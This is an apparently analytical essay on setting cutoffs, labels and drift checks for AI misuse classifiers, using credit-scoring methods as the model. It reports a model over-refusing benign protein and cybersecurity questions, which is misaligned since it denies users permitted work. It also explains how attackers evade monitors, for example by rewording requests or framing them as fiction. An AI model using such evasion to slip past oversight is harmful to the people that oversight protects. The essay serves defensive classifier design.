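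| Rating | Benign per harmful | Conversations flagged, with all higher ratings | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 20,398 | 40% | 1.96% |
| 3 | 600 | 200,680 | 70% | 0.35% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 1,000,800 | 90% | 0.09% |
| 0 or 1 | 90,000 | 10,000,000 | 100% | 0.01% |

Flagging the top rating is worthwhile only if missing a harmful request is more than about 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If each false alarm wasted five minutes, stopping one harmful request would take about four hours. That seems reasonable for preventing working malware, but perhaps not for preventing a rude poem. To justify flagging a rating of 3 as well, the operator would have to accept 50 wasted hours for each additional harmful request stopped.

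Conversations rated 3 produce 600 false alarms per catch, so an operator who considers a miss as bad as 400 false alarms should let them through. The overall precision can hide this, because flagging ratings 3 and 4 together produces about 286 false alarms per catch on average, which is below the operator's limit.

On a card that starts at zero for an average conversation and reaches even odds at 266 points, the rule becomes

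cutoff = 266 − 20 × log₂(C_FN / C_FP)

A cost ratio of 50 gives a cutoff of 153 points, the same number the card assigns to a rating of 4. A ratio of 600 gives a cutoff of 81, the points for a rating of 3. The same card can have several cutoffs. If a wrong referral to another classifier is a thousandth as bad as a wrong refusal, the cutoff for referral should be about 200 points lower than the cutoff for refusal, other things being equal.

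The rule depends on the assumptions that a flag prevents all of the harm and that the operator knows the base rate, and either may be wrong. A user may find the same help elsewhere. If flags prevent only half the harm, flagging conversations with the top rating is worthwhile only when a miss is more than 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1 in 100,000 conversations were harmful, every value in the cost column would be ten times as high, and the correct cutoff on the old card would be 66 points higher.

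### DeepMind's weights

Kramár and colleagues chose the cutoff for each Gemini probe by minimising a weighted average of its error rates. The weights are 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false positives on security questions that resemble attacks. They justify these weights by saying that attacks are very rare and that a probe should almost never flag ordinary prompts but can occasionally flag a question that looks like an attack.

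It may seem that these weights make a false alarm ten times as important as a miss. But they apply to rates, and one false alarm barely changes the false positive rate when there are 9,999,000 benign conversations. One miss changes the miss rate by a thousandth. At the invented base rate, then,

false alarms per miss = (5 / 50) × (9,999,000 / 1,000) ≈ 1,000

So under these weights, one miss still counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. This conversion is approximate, and Kramár and colleagues do not make it themselves. It assumes one dataset of ordinary traffic and one of attacks, which matches the data they used to set the cutoffs. The weight of 2 affected only their comparison of finished probes.

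With these weights, the operator would flag specificity ratings 3 and 4. The total of 50 × false positive rate + 5 × miss rate is then 2.5, compared with 3.1 for flagging only rating 4 and 5.5 for flagging ratings 2, 3 and 4.

In an earlier version, misses had a weight of 1, which corresponds to about 200 false alarms per miss. Kramár and colleagues changed the weight after seeing how many attacks the probes missed. The table shows the results for the type of probe they eventually selected.

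| | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Security questions resembling attacks flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |

With the invented traffic, and counting only short attacks, the change would catch about 81 more harmful conversations and add about 49,000 false alarms, or roughly 600 for each additional catch. That ratio lies between the two cost ratios, as it should. The revision was reasonable, but it also shows that the weights express a preference, since the researchers could not have determined from the data whether 5 or 1 was right.

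The low weight on security questions can also mislead. If these questions make up 1% of benign traffic, wrongly flagging one changes their error rate about 99 times as much as wrongly flagging an ordinary prompt changes the rate for ordinary prompts. Even with a weight of 2 on security questions and 50 on ordinary prompts, each wrongly flagged security question counts about four times as much as a wrongly flagged ordinary prompt. The two would count equally if security questions made up about 4% of benign traffic. An operator that wants to compare harms to individual users should assign weights to individual conversations and use the error rates only to measure the classifier.

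### A ceiling on precision

When harm is rare, the flag rate alone limits how often flags can be right:

precision = recall × base rate / flag rate

Recall can't exceed 100%, so precision can't exceed the base rate divided by the flag rate. A classifier that flags 0.05% of traffic, the rate Cunningham and colleagues report for their system, would flag 5,000 of the ten million invented conversations. Only 1,000 of the ten million are harmful, so its precision would be 20% if it found all of them and 10% if it found half. If the base rate were 1 in 100,000, precision couldn't exceed 2% at the same flag rate.

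When harm is rare, most flags can be wrong even if a classifier flags few conversations. A classifier with low precision can still be good. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, a precision of 10% means that a flagged conversation is 1,000 times as likely to be harmful as an average one.

An image classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026 to detect child sexual abuse material illustrates the formula. OpenAI announced it in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, and that its flags would be about twice as likely to be correct. These figures are consistent, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52%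 of the flags multiplies precision by 1.9.

The classifier's early users had quite different results. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, while invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The companies measured different outcomes and probably used different cutoffs. Even with the same cutoff and definition, precision would rise from 25% to 72% if abuse were about eight times as common in one company's uploads as in the other's. OpenAI's model card (2026) has a section on understanding precision in live use, and anyone adopting a classifier built elsewhere needs that kind of guidance. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcome the card's detail on the trade-off between precision and recall, and say that such information helps organisations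 decide where to set thresholds and when to involve human reviewers.

Measuring such small rates takes a lot of data. If an operator tests a card on 3,000 benign conversations and it flags none, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.1%. On the invented traffic, that would mean 10,000 false alarms, and precision would be about 7% if the card caught 800 harmful conversations. Recall is also uncertain, because there are so few harmful cases to test on. A card that catches 16 out of 20 has an estimated recall of 80%, but the true figure could easily be from 58% to 92%.

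### "What is protein?"

Complaints about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 give some idea of how false alarms affect users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a user who asked "What is protein?" was switched to a weaker model. A day or so later, the same question got a normal answer. According to Robotwave's *AI Waves 13*, Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, found that the model refused anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Another user, Matt Suiche, was downgraded when he asked for secure code. Anthropic conceded that it had made the safeguards too strict.

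These are anecdotes from people who had reason to complain, so they don't tell us how common false alarms were, but they do show that some do much more harm than others. Someone who wants to know what protein is loses a few seconds, and the weaker model can probably answer just as well. A security researcher may lose an afternoon, or take the work to another company's model. False alarms on questions that resemble attacks may therefore not be the least harmful kind, because the users most likely to trigger them include people who defend systems for a living.

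The harm from a false alarm also depends on whether users know about the flag. Anthropic originally planned to weaken Fable 5's answers to some questions about building advanced AI without telling the user. The research platform alphaXiv objected that a researcher whose experiment failed could not tell whether the idea, the code or the provider was at fault. Anthropic quickly changed the plan, and *Behold Mythos!* reports that users would get a notice for these questions too. A visible false alarm wastes less time than a hidden one, so an operator that notifies users can justify a somewhat lower cutoff.

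Understanding AI attributes the strict safeguards to the model's hacking ability, since Fable 5 without them would be as capable as the restricted model it is based on. Under the cost rule, a more capable model makes a miss more harmful, which lowers the cutoff even if the classifier and the users stay the same. An operator would therefore have to reconsider the cutoff with each new model, but might not need to change the points on the card.

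### One cost ratio for every harm

So far, we have treated all misses as equally bad. Suppose instead that missing a request for a phishing email is as bad as 100 false alarms, and missing a request for a biological weapon is as bad as 1,000,000. One conversation has a 1% chance of containing a phishing request and no chance of containing a weapons request. Another has a 0.01% chance of containing a weapons request and no chance of containing a phishing request.

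A card that predicts only whether a conversation is harmful would rank the first as a hundred times riskier. But the expected cost of ignoring it is equal to one false alarm, and the expected cost of ignoring the second is equal to 100. No single cutoff on that card can get both right without flagging every conversation with a probability above 0.01%, the average for all traffic. With several harms, the rule should be to flag if

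Σ p_k × C_k > (1 − Σ p_k) × C_FP

where p_k is the probability of harm k and C_k the cost of missing it. One cost ratio is enough only if the harms are about equally serious, or if every suspicious conversation has roughly the same mix of them.

The operator could fit a card for each harm and give each its own cutoff, but the worst harms usually have the fewest examples. The operator could instead fit one card and weight each harmful example by its severity. The fitted odds then represent expected harm instead of probability, and the operator flags a conversation when the expected harm of ignoring it exceeds that of a false alarm. This is a legitimate use of weights, provided that nobody reads the result as a probability. But if 980 examples have a weight of 100 and 20 have a weight of 1,000,000, the 20 dominate the fit so much that the card is about as noisy as one fitted to 20 examples.

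The rule also behaves strangely when a miss is considered far worse than a false alarm. If 20 of the ten million conversations sought biological weapons, the base rate would be 1 in 500,000. If a miss were as bad as 1,000,000 false alarms, the operator should flag any conversation with a risk above 1 in 1,000,000, so even an average conversation would be flagged. Anthropic's decision to block almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5 looks like a version of this policy restricted to one subject. But the result depends on how much worse a miss is assumed to be, which no experiment can determine. If a miss were as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the operator would flag only conversations at least 50 times as risky as average.

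The harm from misses can also fall unequally on the people a classifier is meant to protect. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the main signal of OpenAI's image classifier caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If the test images are representative, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. Neither an average recall nor a cost ratio that treats all misses alike would have revealed this. An operator could lower the cutoff for the group the classifier serves worst, but this would produce more false alarms and require knowing which group a case belongs to. For a misuse scorecard, the obvious check is to compare recall between languages, which requires confirmed harmful examples in each one.

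Operators that can't agree on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm often set a limit on false alarms instead. Kramár and colleagues tried hard limits on the false positive rate, but dropped them because the measure jumped abruptly when a probe crossed the limit. Even with a limit, every cutoff implies a ratio of how bad a miss is to how bad a false alarm is. On the invented card, an operator that flags conversations at 153 points or more is treating one miss as equal to 50 false alarms, even if nobody chose that number. With a separate card for each harm, an auditor could work out all the implied ratios and compare them. If the ratio for biological weapons were lower than the one for phishing, the operator would need to justify the difference.

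## Labels: a loan default against a judgement about text

The points, cutoffs and cost ratios described so far depend on knowing which conversations were harmful. A lender learns which loans were bad by waiting to see who repays, but an AI company usually has only the text of a conversation and someone's judgement of it.

### Ninety days late

Before building a card, a lender writes down what counts as a bad loan. Typically, a loan is bad if the borrower falls 90 days behind on a payment within two years of getting it. The payment records then supply the label. The textbook chapter *Data* explains that American credit bureaus receive monthly updates on each account and store the past 24 months as a string, such as "OK OK OK 30 60 OK OK", where the numbers are days overdue. This borrower fell 60 days behind and then caught up, so the loan is good under a 90-day definition but bad under a 60-day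 one.

Deciding whether a loan counts as in default at 60 or 90 days overdue takes judgement, but the lender decides once, for all borrowers. Anyone with a borrower's payment record can then check whether the loan was labelled correctly.

The definition also separates what the lender knew when it made the decision from what happened later. *Data* warns that the period covered by a predictor must end before scoring, since otherwise the model uses information it won't have in practice. On a misuse card, the number of flags on an account would break this rule if it included flags raised after the conversation being scored.

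### Applicants who never got the loan

Rejected applicants have no payment record, and leaving them out of the data can distort the scorecard. Suppose a lender's clerks used to approve people with two late payments only if they had large savings. These borrowers mostly repaid, so two late payments look almost harmless in the loan records. A new scorecard that doesn't include savings will penalize late payments too little and approve people the clerks were right to refuse.

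Lenders try to fill this gap with reject inference, which estimates how the rejected applicants would have repaid. There are several methods:

- **Hard cutoff.** The builder fits a card to the accepted applicants, uses it to score the rejected ones, labels the riskiest of them bad and the rest good, and refits the card on everyone.
- **Fuzzy augmentation.** Each rejected applicant enters the data twice, as a bad case with weight p and as a good one with weight 1 − p, where p is the first card's estimate.
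- **Parcelling.** The builder assumes that rejected applicants default at, say, 1.5 times the rate of accepted ones with similar scores, and assigns labels at random to match.
- **Reweighting.** Accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones count for more.
- **Selection models.** One equation predicts acceptance and another predicts default, and the fit allows their unexplained parts to be correlated.

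None of these methods adds new repayment data. If a lender accepts 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of those 700 default, accepting all 1,000 could have led to anywhere from 35 to 335 defaults.

Fuzzy augmentation shows the problem most clearly. Logistic regression chooses its weights so that

Σ x × (y − p) = 0

where x is an applicant's predictor values, y the label and p the fitted probability. For a rejected applicant, the average label is the first card's own p, so the term is zero at the old weights. Refitting with the same predictors therefore returns exactly the same card, only with smaller standard errors, as if the lender had learned something.

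The other methods do change the card, but only through an assumption. The lender cannot check the factor of 1.5 against its own data. Reweighting assumes that acceptance was unrelated to risk among people with the same recorded values, which is false in the savings example. Selection models depend on an assumed distribution for the unexplained parts, and work best with a predictor that affects acceptance but not default, which is hard to find.

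*Data* nevertheless describes reject inference as essential for models built on newer kinds of data, because the borrowers in that data chose to share it. Remedies that add new information are more reliable. The lender can look up how rejected applicants repaid loans from other companies, or approve a small random sample of them and accept the losses.

### Blocked requests and unreported harm

An AI company has the same gap when it blocks a request. Someone can still read the request and label it, which is more than a lender can do with a rejected application. But the block ends the conversation, and a user who asked how a virus spreads might have gone on to write an exam question or to ask for a way to grow it. If the company labels every blocked request harmful, it is using the hard cutoff method, and the new card will mostly reproduce the old classifier's decisions.

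The company also lacks outcomes for the conversations it allows, whereas a lender learns whether the loans it approves default. If someone uses an AI system to write a keystroke recorder and installs it on a partner's laptop, the victim may never find it. Even if the police find it, they may not know that an AI system wrote it, and they have little reason to tell the company.

The label usually has to describe the text, for example "the user asks for working code that secretly records another person". A written definition helps, as it does in credit, but someone has to apply it to each conversation. The definition also has to cover intent, because a criminal and a paid tester can send the same words.

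### What annotators disagree about

The most direct source of labels is people who read conversations and apply a policy. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fit a small, readable model to each annotator's labels to try to discover which rules that annotator actually follows. They don't ask the annotators because people often can't report their own reasons accurately.

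GPT-4o first lists the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails, a public dataset of prompts and replies. Merging similar entries leaves 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and an embedding model marks about ten of them as present in each text. A logistic regression then predicts the annotator's label:

log-odds of "unsafe" = constant + Σ w_j × [concept j is present], with no w_j below zero

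This is nearly a monotone scorecard with two bins per row. A text counts as safe until enough concepts add points.

The researchers first tried five language models as annotators of replies about drugs and weapons. Any two of them labelled 10% to 20% of the samples differently. The readable models predicted the language models' labels correctly 73% to 82% of the time, and the dataset's original human labels 90% of the time.

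To check that the method finds real differences, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. They found the difference by comparing the two fitted models, using only the labels.

They then turned to a dataset in which 123 people had each rated the same 350 conversations, 43,050 labels in all. For these they used rules of the form "unsafe if A and B are present, or C and D". They found three sources of disagreement:

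| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood task | Raters marked a reply unsafe because the user had been offensive | Better instructions and quality control |
| Unclear policy | The AI changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy didn't cover that | A clearer policy |
| Different values | Millennial raters objected to a kind but evasive reply to a user who said the Earth is flat, while older raters more often accepted it | A decision about whose view counts |

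A majority vote treats all three the same way. The first could be especially damaging for a misuse scorecard, because raters who judge the reply instead of the request will label a harmful request benign whenever the AI refused it.

Oesterling and colleagues stress that their models show what annotators disagree on, but not why, and that the group differences are not causal. Their data also includes misinformation and insults, which people probably disagree about more than requests for malware. They suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's model, so that it also flags what those groups consider harmful. Added rules can never reduce the number of flags, so where harmful requests are rare, an operator would need to count the extra false alarms before adopting them.

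Language models can label far more conversations than people can. Anthropic uses its own models to grade replies in safety evaluations, with human review as an additional check. But a model's mistakes tend to follow a pattern, and if the same model supplies both the ratings used as the card's predictors and the labels, the same mistakes can appear in both.

### Synthetic prompts and red teams

For some harms, an operator has almost no real examples and has to write synthetic ones. Experts at the US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year testing Claude and drew up a list of warning signs in conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic used synthetic prompts based on this list to train and test a classifier, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged no harmless ones, and was 96%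 accurate overall.

If these figures come from a single test, about three quarters of its prompts were harmful, because missing 5.2% of the harmful prompts produced an overall error of about 4%. Real traffic is almost all harmless. In the earlier example, the false positive rate had to be 0.008% for half of the flags to be right. To be confident that the rate is below that, an operator would have to test about 37,500 harmless conversations without a single flag.

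Synthetic examples also reflect what their author was asked to write. Suppose an operator asks a language model to write 1,000 requests for complete weapons instructions. All of them would get a 4 for operational specificity, and that row would receive 179 points instead of 153. Vaguer requests would seem to carry no risk because the operator hadn't asked for any.

Red-team exercises, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers, produce more varied attempts and can cover harms that no known user has sought. But red-teamers often know which classifier they are attacking and try many wordings in a row, so their examples over-represent its weak points. A scorecard trained on them might give points for a burst of rephrased requests that a real attacker would never send.

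### Cases from investigations

Investigators' labels are the most convincing, because investigators can look at a whole account and at evidence from outside the company, but these labels are also the least representative. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and presents them as the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse.

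Investigators also label a whole operation, but a scorecard needs a label for each conversation. One espionage group used AI to register domains and set up hosting for its phishing emails, and either request could look harmless by itself. In another case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used a stolen API key belonging to one of their targets to attack other organisations for about three weeks. If the operator labelled everything sent with that key as harmful, it could mislabel the victim's own work.

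Finding such operations requires access to past conversations. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because attacks may become visible only across many requests. If a customer's data isn't kept at all, nobody can go back and label it.

Even a confirmed case may have no observed outcome, only a judgement about what might have followed. For example, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026) quotes the company as saying it blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

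Hash matching is the closest equivalent to a loan's payment record. It compares an uploaded image with digital fingerprints of known child abuse material. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such cases. Hash matching produced 12,614 (84%), and a classifier for new material produced 2,018. Only 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar conduct, which someone often has to recognise from a conversation. The most reliable labels therefore mostly cover material that somebody had already identified.

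### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a mistake similar to a lender accidentally approving every applicant. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that caused this also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged.

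Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 screen everything the contractors had written in that period. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the results:

| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

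About 95% of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged came from Anthropic's own teams or from people whose job was to ask for harmful things, so an operator that used those flags as labels would have built a scorecard that detects testers.

The result is reassuring about the contractors but weak evidence about the public, who aren't doing paid tasks. Staff also read only flagged transcripts, so they couldn't tell how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 had missed.

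Setting aside the red-teaming transcripts could also exclude requests from someone with real malicious intent. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. If five of the 378 transcripts came from such a person, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them only about a third of the time. The reader might not notice it even then, because the person would be asking for the same things as an honest red-teamer.

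### Ten thousand false labels

Suppose a language model labels all ten million invented conversations. It finds every harmful one and is wrong about only 0.1% of the benign ones. That would be an excellent labeller, yet

false labels = 0.001 × 9,999,000 ≈ 10,000

There are only 1,000 true ones, so about 91% of the conversations labelled harmful are benign.

If the errors fall at random, the false cases are spread over the bins like ordinary traffic. Let π be the share of harmful labels that are correct, here 0.091. The weight of evidence (WoE) then becomes

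observed WoE = ln(π × e^(true WoE) + 1 − π)

For an operational specificity rating of 4, the true ratio of 200 falls to 19. The next table shows the effect on every row. In its last column, people have reread everything labelled harmful, and 90% of the remaining labels are correct.

| Rating | Correct points | Points with 0.1% false labels | Points after a second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −63 | −2 | −46 |
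| 2 | 26 | 4 | 25 |
| 3 | 81 | 26 | 78 |
| 4 | 153 | 85 | 150 |

The false labels also make harm look eleven times as common as it is, which adds about 69 points to the score of an average conversation.

Labelling errors that follow a pattern can distort the points for a particular row. Suppose half of the false labels fall on benign conversations rated 4, because the labeller mistakes detailed questions from virologists for misuse. The row for a rating of 4 would then get 167 points, which is too many. A test on the same labels wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it would count the virologists' conversations as correct detections.

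Missed cases distort the points much less, provided they are random. If the labeller missed 200 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, these would be counted among almost ten million benign ones, and the points would barely change. But if it missed every request disguised as fiction, the data would provide no basis for giving points to the features that distinguish such requests.

### A second reading and a random audit

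In two-stage labelling, a cheap labeller checks all the traffic and people read only the conversations it flags. Here they would read about 11,000, which would take about 900 hours at five minutes each. If they confirm 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly confirm 1% of the benign ones, 900 true labels and 100 false ones remain. The last column of the table assumes this result, and its points for ratings 2, 3 and 4 are almost correct.

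The second stage can also discard real cases. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes two stages that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. The second cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true positives. Reading the conversations again also won't help if the readers share the first labeller's view of virologists.

A second reading also cannot recover harmful conversations that the first labeller never flagged. The operator has to audit unflagged traffic to find them. If the labeller missed 200, they make up about 1 in 50,000 of the unflagged conversations. Reading 3,000 of these at random would take 250 hours and would probably find none. That result would show only that the labeller missed fewer than about 10,000, which is ten times the total number of harmful conversations.

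An audit can find more missed cases if it samples the riskier bins more heavily. If the missed cases have the same mix of ratings as the other harmful cases, about 80 of them are among the roughly 20,000 unflagged conversations rated 4. Reading 3,000 of those conversations would turn up about 12 missed cases. Each would represent roughly seven conversations, so the builder could add it to the harmful cases with a weight of about seven.

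The operator would still need to sample the lowest bin, since a user who fools the labeller may fool the extractor too. About 20 of the missed cases would be in that bin, among nine million benign conversations, so reviewers would have to read 450,000 conversations to expect to find one.

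## Drift and adversaries

A scorecard's points come from one period's traffic and stay the same until somebody refits the card, even as users, products and attackers change. Lenders routinely check for such changes, but their standard measure would miss almost any change in rare harm.

### How lenders monitor a card

The checks begin before the card goes into use, with out-of-time validation. The builder might fit the card to loans made from January to September and test it on loans made from October to December. A random split would put both periods in the training data and hide any change between them.

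After that, the lender has to wait up to two years to find out which new borrowers default. Until then, it can only check whether recent applicants score differently from those in the original data. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = sum over bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 50% of applicants used to score below 40 points, 30% scored from 40 to 60, and 20% scored higher. If the shares are now 35%, 35% and 30%, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.10. Lenders commonly start to investigate at 0.1 and consider rebuilding the scorecard at 0.25, though Sudjianto and Burakov give stricter thresholds of 0.02 and 0.10. They also show that PSI uses the same formula as information value, but compares two periods instead of good and bad borrowers.

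PSI measures only how much scores have shifted, and the remedy depends on the cause. If a recession doubles every applicant's odds of default, the card still ranks applicants correctly, and the lender can recalibrate it by adding ln 2 to the constant. On a card where 20 points double the odds and more points mean more risk, this is the same as lowering the cutoff by 20 points. If late payments no longer predict default as well as they did, the lender has to refit the points using new loans with known outcomes.

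Credit data also changes over time. Recessions change who applies and who defaults, and some applicants deliberately raise their scores, for instance by paying down a credit card just before applying or paying to join a stranger's account with a good payment history. If these tricks let in bad borrowers, the lender eventually sees the losses, whereas an AI company usually has no comparable signal that it has missed harmful requests.

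### Four hundred cases in ten million

In the invented traffic, 400 of the 1,000 harmful conversations have an operational specificity rating of 4. Suppose the users behind those 400 learn to write requests that get the lowest rating instead, and nothing else changes.

| Rating | Conversations before | Conversations after | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 8,999,200 | 8,999,600 | 0.000000002 |
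| 2 | 800,120 | 800,120 | 0 |
| 3 | 180,282 | 180,282 | 0 |
| 4 | 20,398 | 19,998 | 0.0000008 |

If the operator flags only conversations rated 4, recall has dropped from 40% to zero. PSI is about 0.0000008 and would have to be 125,000 times as large to reach the 0.1 alarm level. Sudjianto and Burakov propose a significance test for PSI instead of fixed alarm levels, but a chi-squared test on these counts would not be significant, because two random samples of ten million conversations from unchanged traffic would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

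The alarm would not go off either if harmful requests rose from 1,000 to 100,000 with the same mix of ratings, because PSI would be only 0.005. But a harmless change can easily trigger it. If a popular new coding feature raised the share of conversations rated 2 from 8% to 20%, and the lowest bin's share fell by the same amount, PSI would be 0.13.

PSI can even miss a serious fault in the extractor. Suppose an update makes the language model give the value 4 five times as often as before. The operator would get about 100,000 flags instead of 20,000, but PSI would be only 0.013, which counts as stable even by the stricter standard. A daily count of flags would reveal the fault at once.

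### Where to look instead

To detect a change in harmful conversations, the operator needs to examine harmful conversations, for example by recording the score of every case that investigators confirm. If 40% of confirmed cases normally score 4 and nothing has changed, the chance that none of the next 20 scores 4 is about 1 in 27,000.

This works only for cases found without the card's help, since every case the card flagged has a high score. Outside tips are therefore especially useful. For example, Anthropic found an influence operation in the Central African Republic after researchers who track the Wagner Group alerted the company to it.

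The operator can also have red-teamers write 100 new harmful requests each month and track how many the card flags. A fall from 80 to 60 would be hard to explain by chance. The requests need to be new, because repeating old ones only tests whether the extractor or the card has changed. But the red-teamers may not think of the tactics that real users try.

Reviewing a random sample of low-scoring conversations could find misuse that nobody has reported or imagined, but it takes a great deal of work, as does auditing unflagged traffic. After the change in the example, reviewers would need about 1,500 hours, on average, to find one harmful conversation in the lowest bin. The operator could have a stronger language model read the sample first and send reviewers only the conversations that look suspicious, but both models might miss the same things.

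### A dataset the classifier has never seen

An operator without a long record of dated traffic can still test a classifier on data from an unfamiliar source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) does this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The malicious prompts, 47% of the total, include harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails or other data that an AI agent reads. The main classifier is a logistic regression on a language model's activations.

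In ordinary cross-validation, the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. Fomin compared this with holding out one whole dataset at a time and training on the rest. The table gives the AUROC for each underlying model.

| Model | Cross-validation | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

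Results also varied widely between datasets. With Llama, the classifier caught 90.8% of the prompts in one unfamiliar set of harmful requests but only 42.8% in another. At its default threshold, it flagged 6.8% of prompts from the benign datasets, which would mean about 680,000 false alarms in ten million conversations.

Part of the problem may be that the datasets are easy to tell apart. Six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a classifier can label those prompts correctly just by identifying their source. Another logistic regression, using sparse-autoencoder features, identified a prompt's source 96.6% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

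### Which weights depend on one source

Fomin also measured how much each feature's weight depends on a single dataset. Let w be the feature's weight in the full model and w₍₋ᵢ₎ its weight when dataset i is left out. Then

retention = the smallest value of w₍₋ᵢ₎ / w over all datasets i

A retention near 1 means the weight is about the same whichever dataset is left out. A value near zero means the weight came mostly from one dataset, and a negative value means the weight changes sign without that dataset.

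Fomin counted a feature as a dataset shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that standard, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts in Llama and 44% in Gemma. The limit is arbitrary, and Llama's figure would be 14% with a limit of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Still, measuring retention reveals problems that comparing a feature's frequency in malicious and benign prompts would miss. One feature was much more common in malicious prompts but kept only 3% of its weight when one dataset was left out.

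Fomin tried seven standard remedies for the shortcuts, such as giving small datasets more weight and removing the directions in the activations that best identify the source, but none fixed the classifier. They changed accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Deleting the 14 shortcut features from the Llama model barely changed its AUROC, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. Removing the source directions reduced accuracy, probably because they also carry some information about harm.

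Retention is easy to compute for a scorecard because each row has one number and refitting takes seconds. On the invented card, a specificity rating of 4 is worth 216 points more than the lowest bin. The builder could refit the card leaving out, in turn, the synthetic prompts, the red-team prompts and the cases from investigations. If leaving out the synthetic prompts cut the difference from 216 points to 65, retention would be 0.3, and most of the row's points would come from the way somebody wrote those prompts.

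With few harmful examples, the points also change by chance. The builder should compare the change after each removal with the change after removing the same number of harmful examples at random. A neural network is harder to check this way because it has no single weight for each named predictor.

### A new model behind the ratings

AI companies also replace the language models that a classifier depends on. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether a probe still works after such a change. The training data was XSTest, 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words. For example, one safe prompt is a question about how to kill a Python process.

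Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four open base models and applied it unchanged to two successors of that model. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027, so the probes ranked prompts about as well as they had on the base models. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the change ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

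This is surprising because the models' internal representations had changed considerably. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. But a linear probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, so changes at right angles to the weights don't affect it, and some of the rotation was probably of this kind.

Thresholds transferred much less well between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation, so some of the "benign" labels may be debatable. Fomin similarly found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset.

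An operator that replaces the model behind its scorecard should therefore set the cutoff again using its own traffic, even if the AUROC is unchanged. The successor models in this study were closely related to the originals. If the ratings came from an unrelated model, the scorecard might also rank requests less accurately.

### The Jury and the Contestant

The changes in these experiments were not responses to the classifier. Hardt and colleagues modelled what happens when people do respond in *Strategic Classification* (2015), which describes a game with two players. The Jury publishes a classifier. The Contestant, who knows how it works, then changes some of the facts it uses, at a cost. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, write the choice that each user faces as

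choose x′ to maximise f(x′) − α × c(x, x′)
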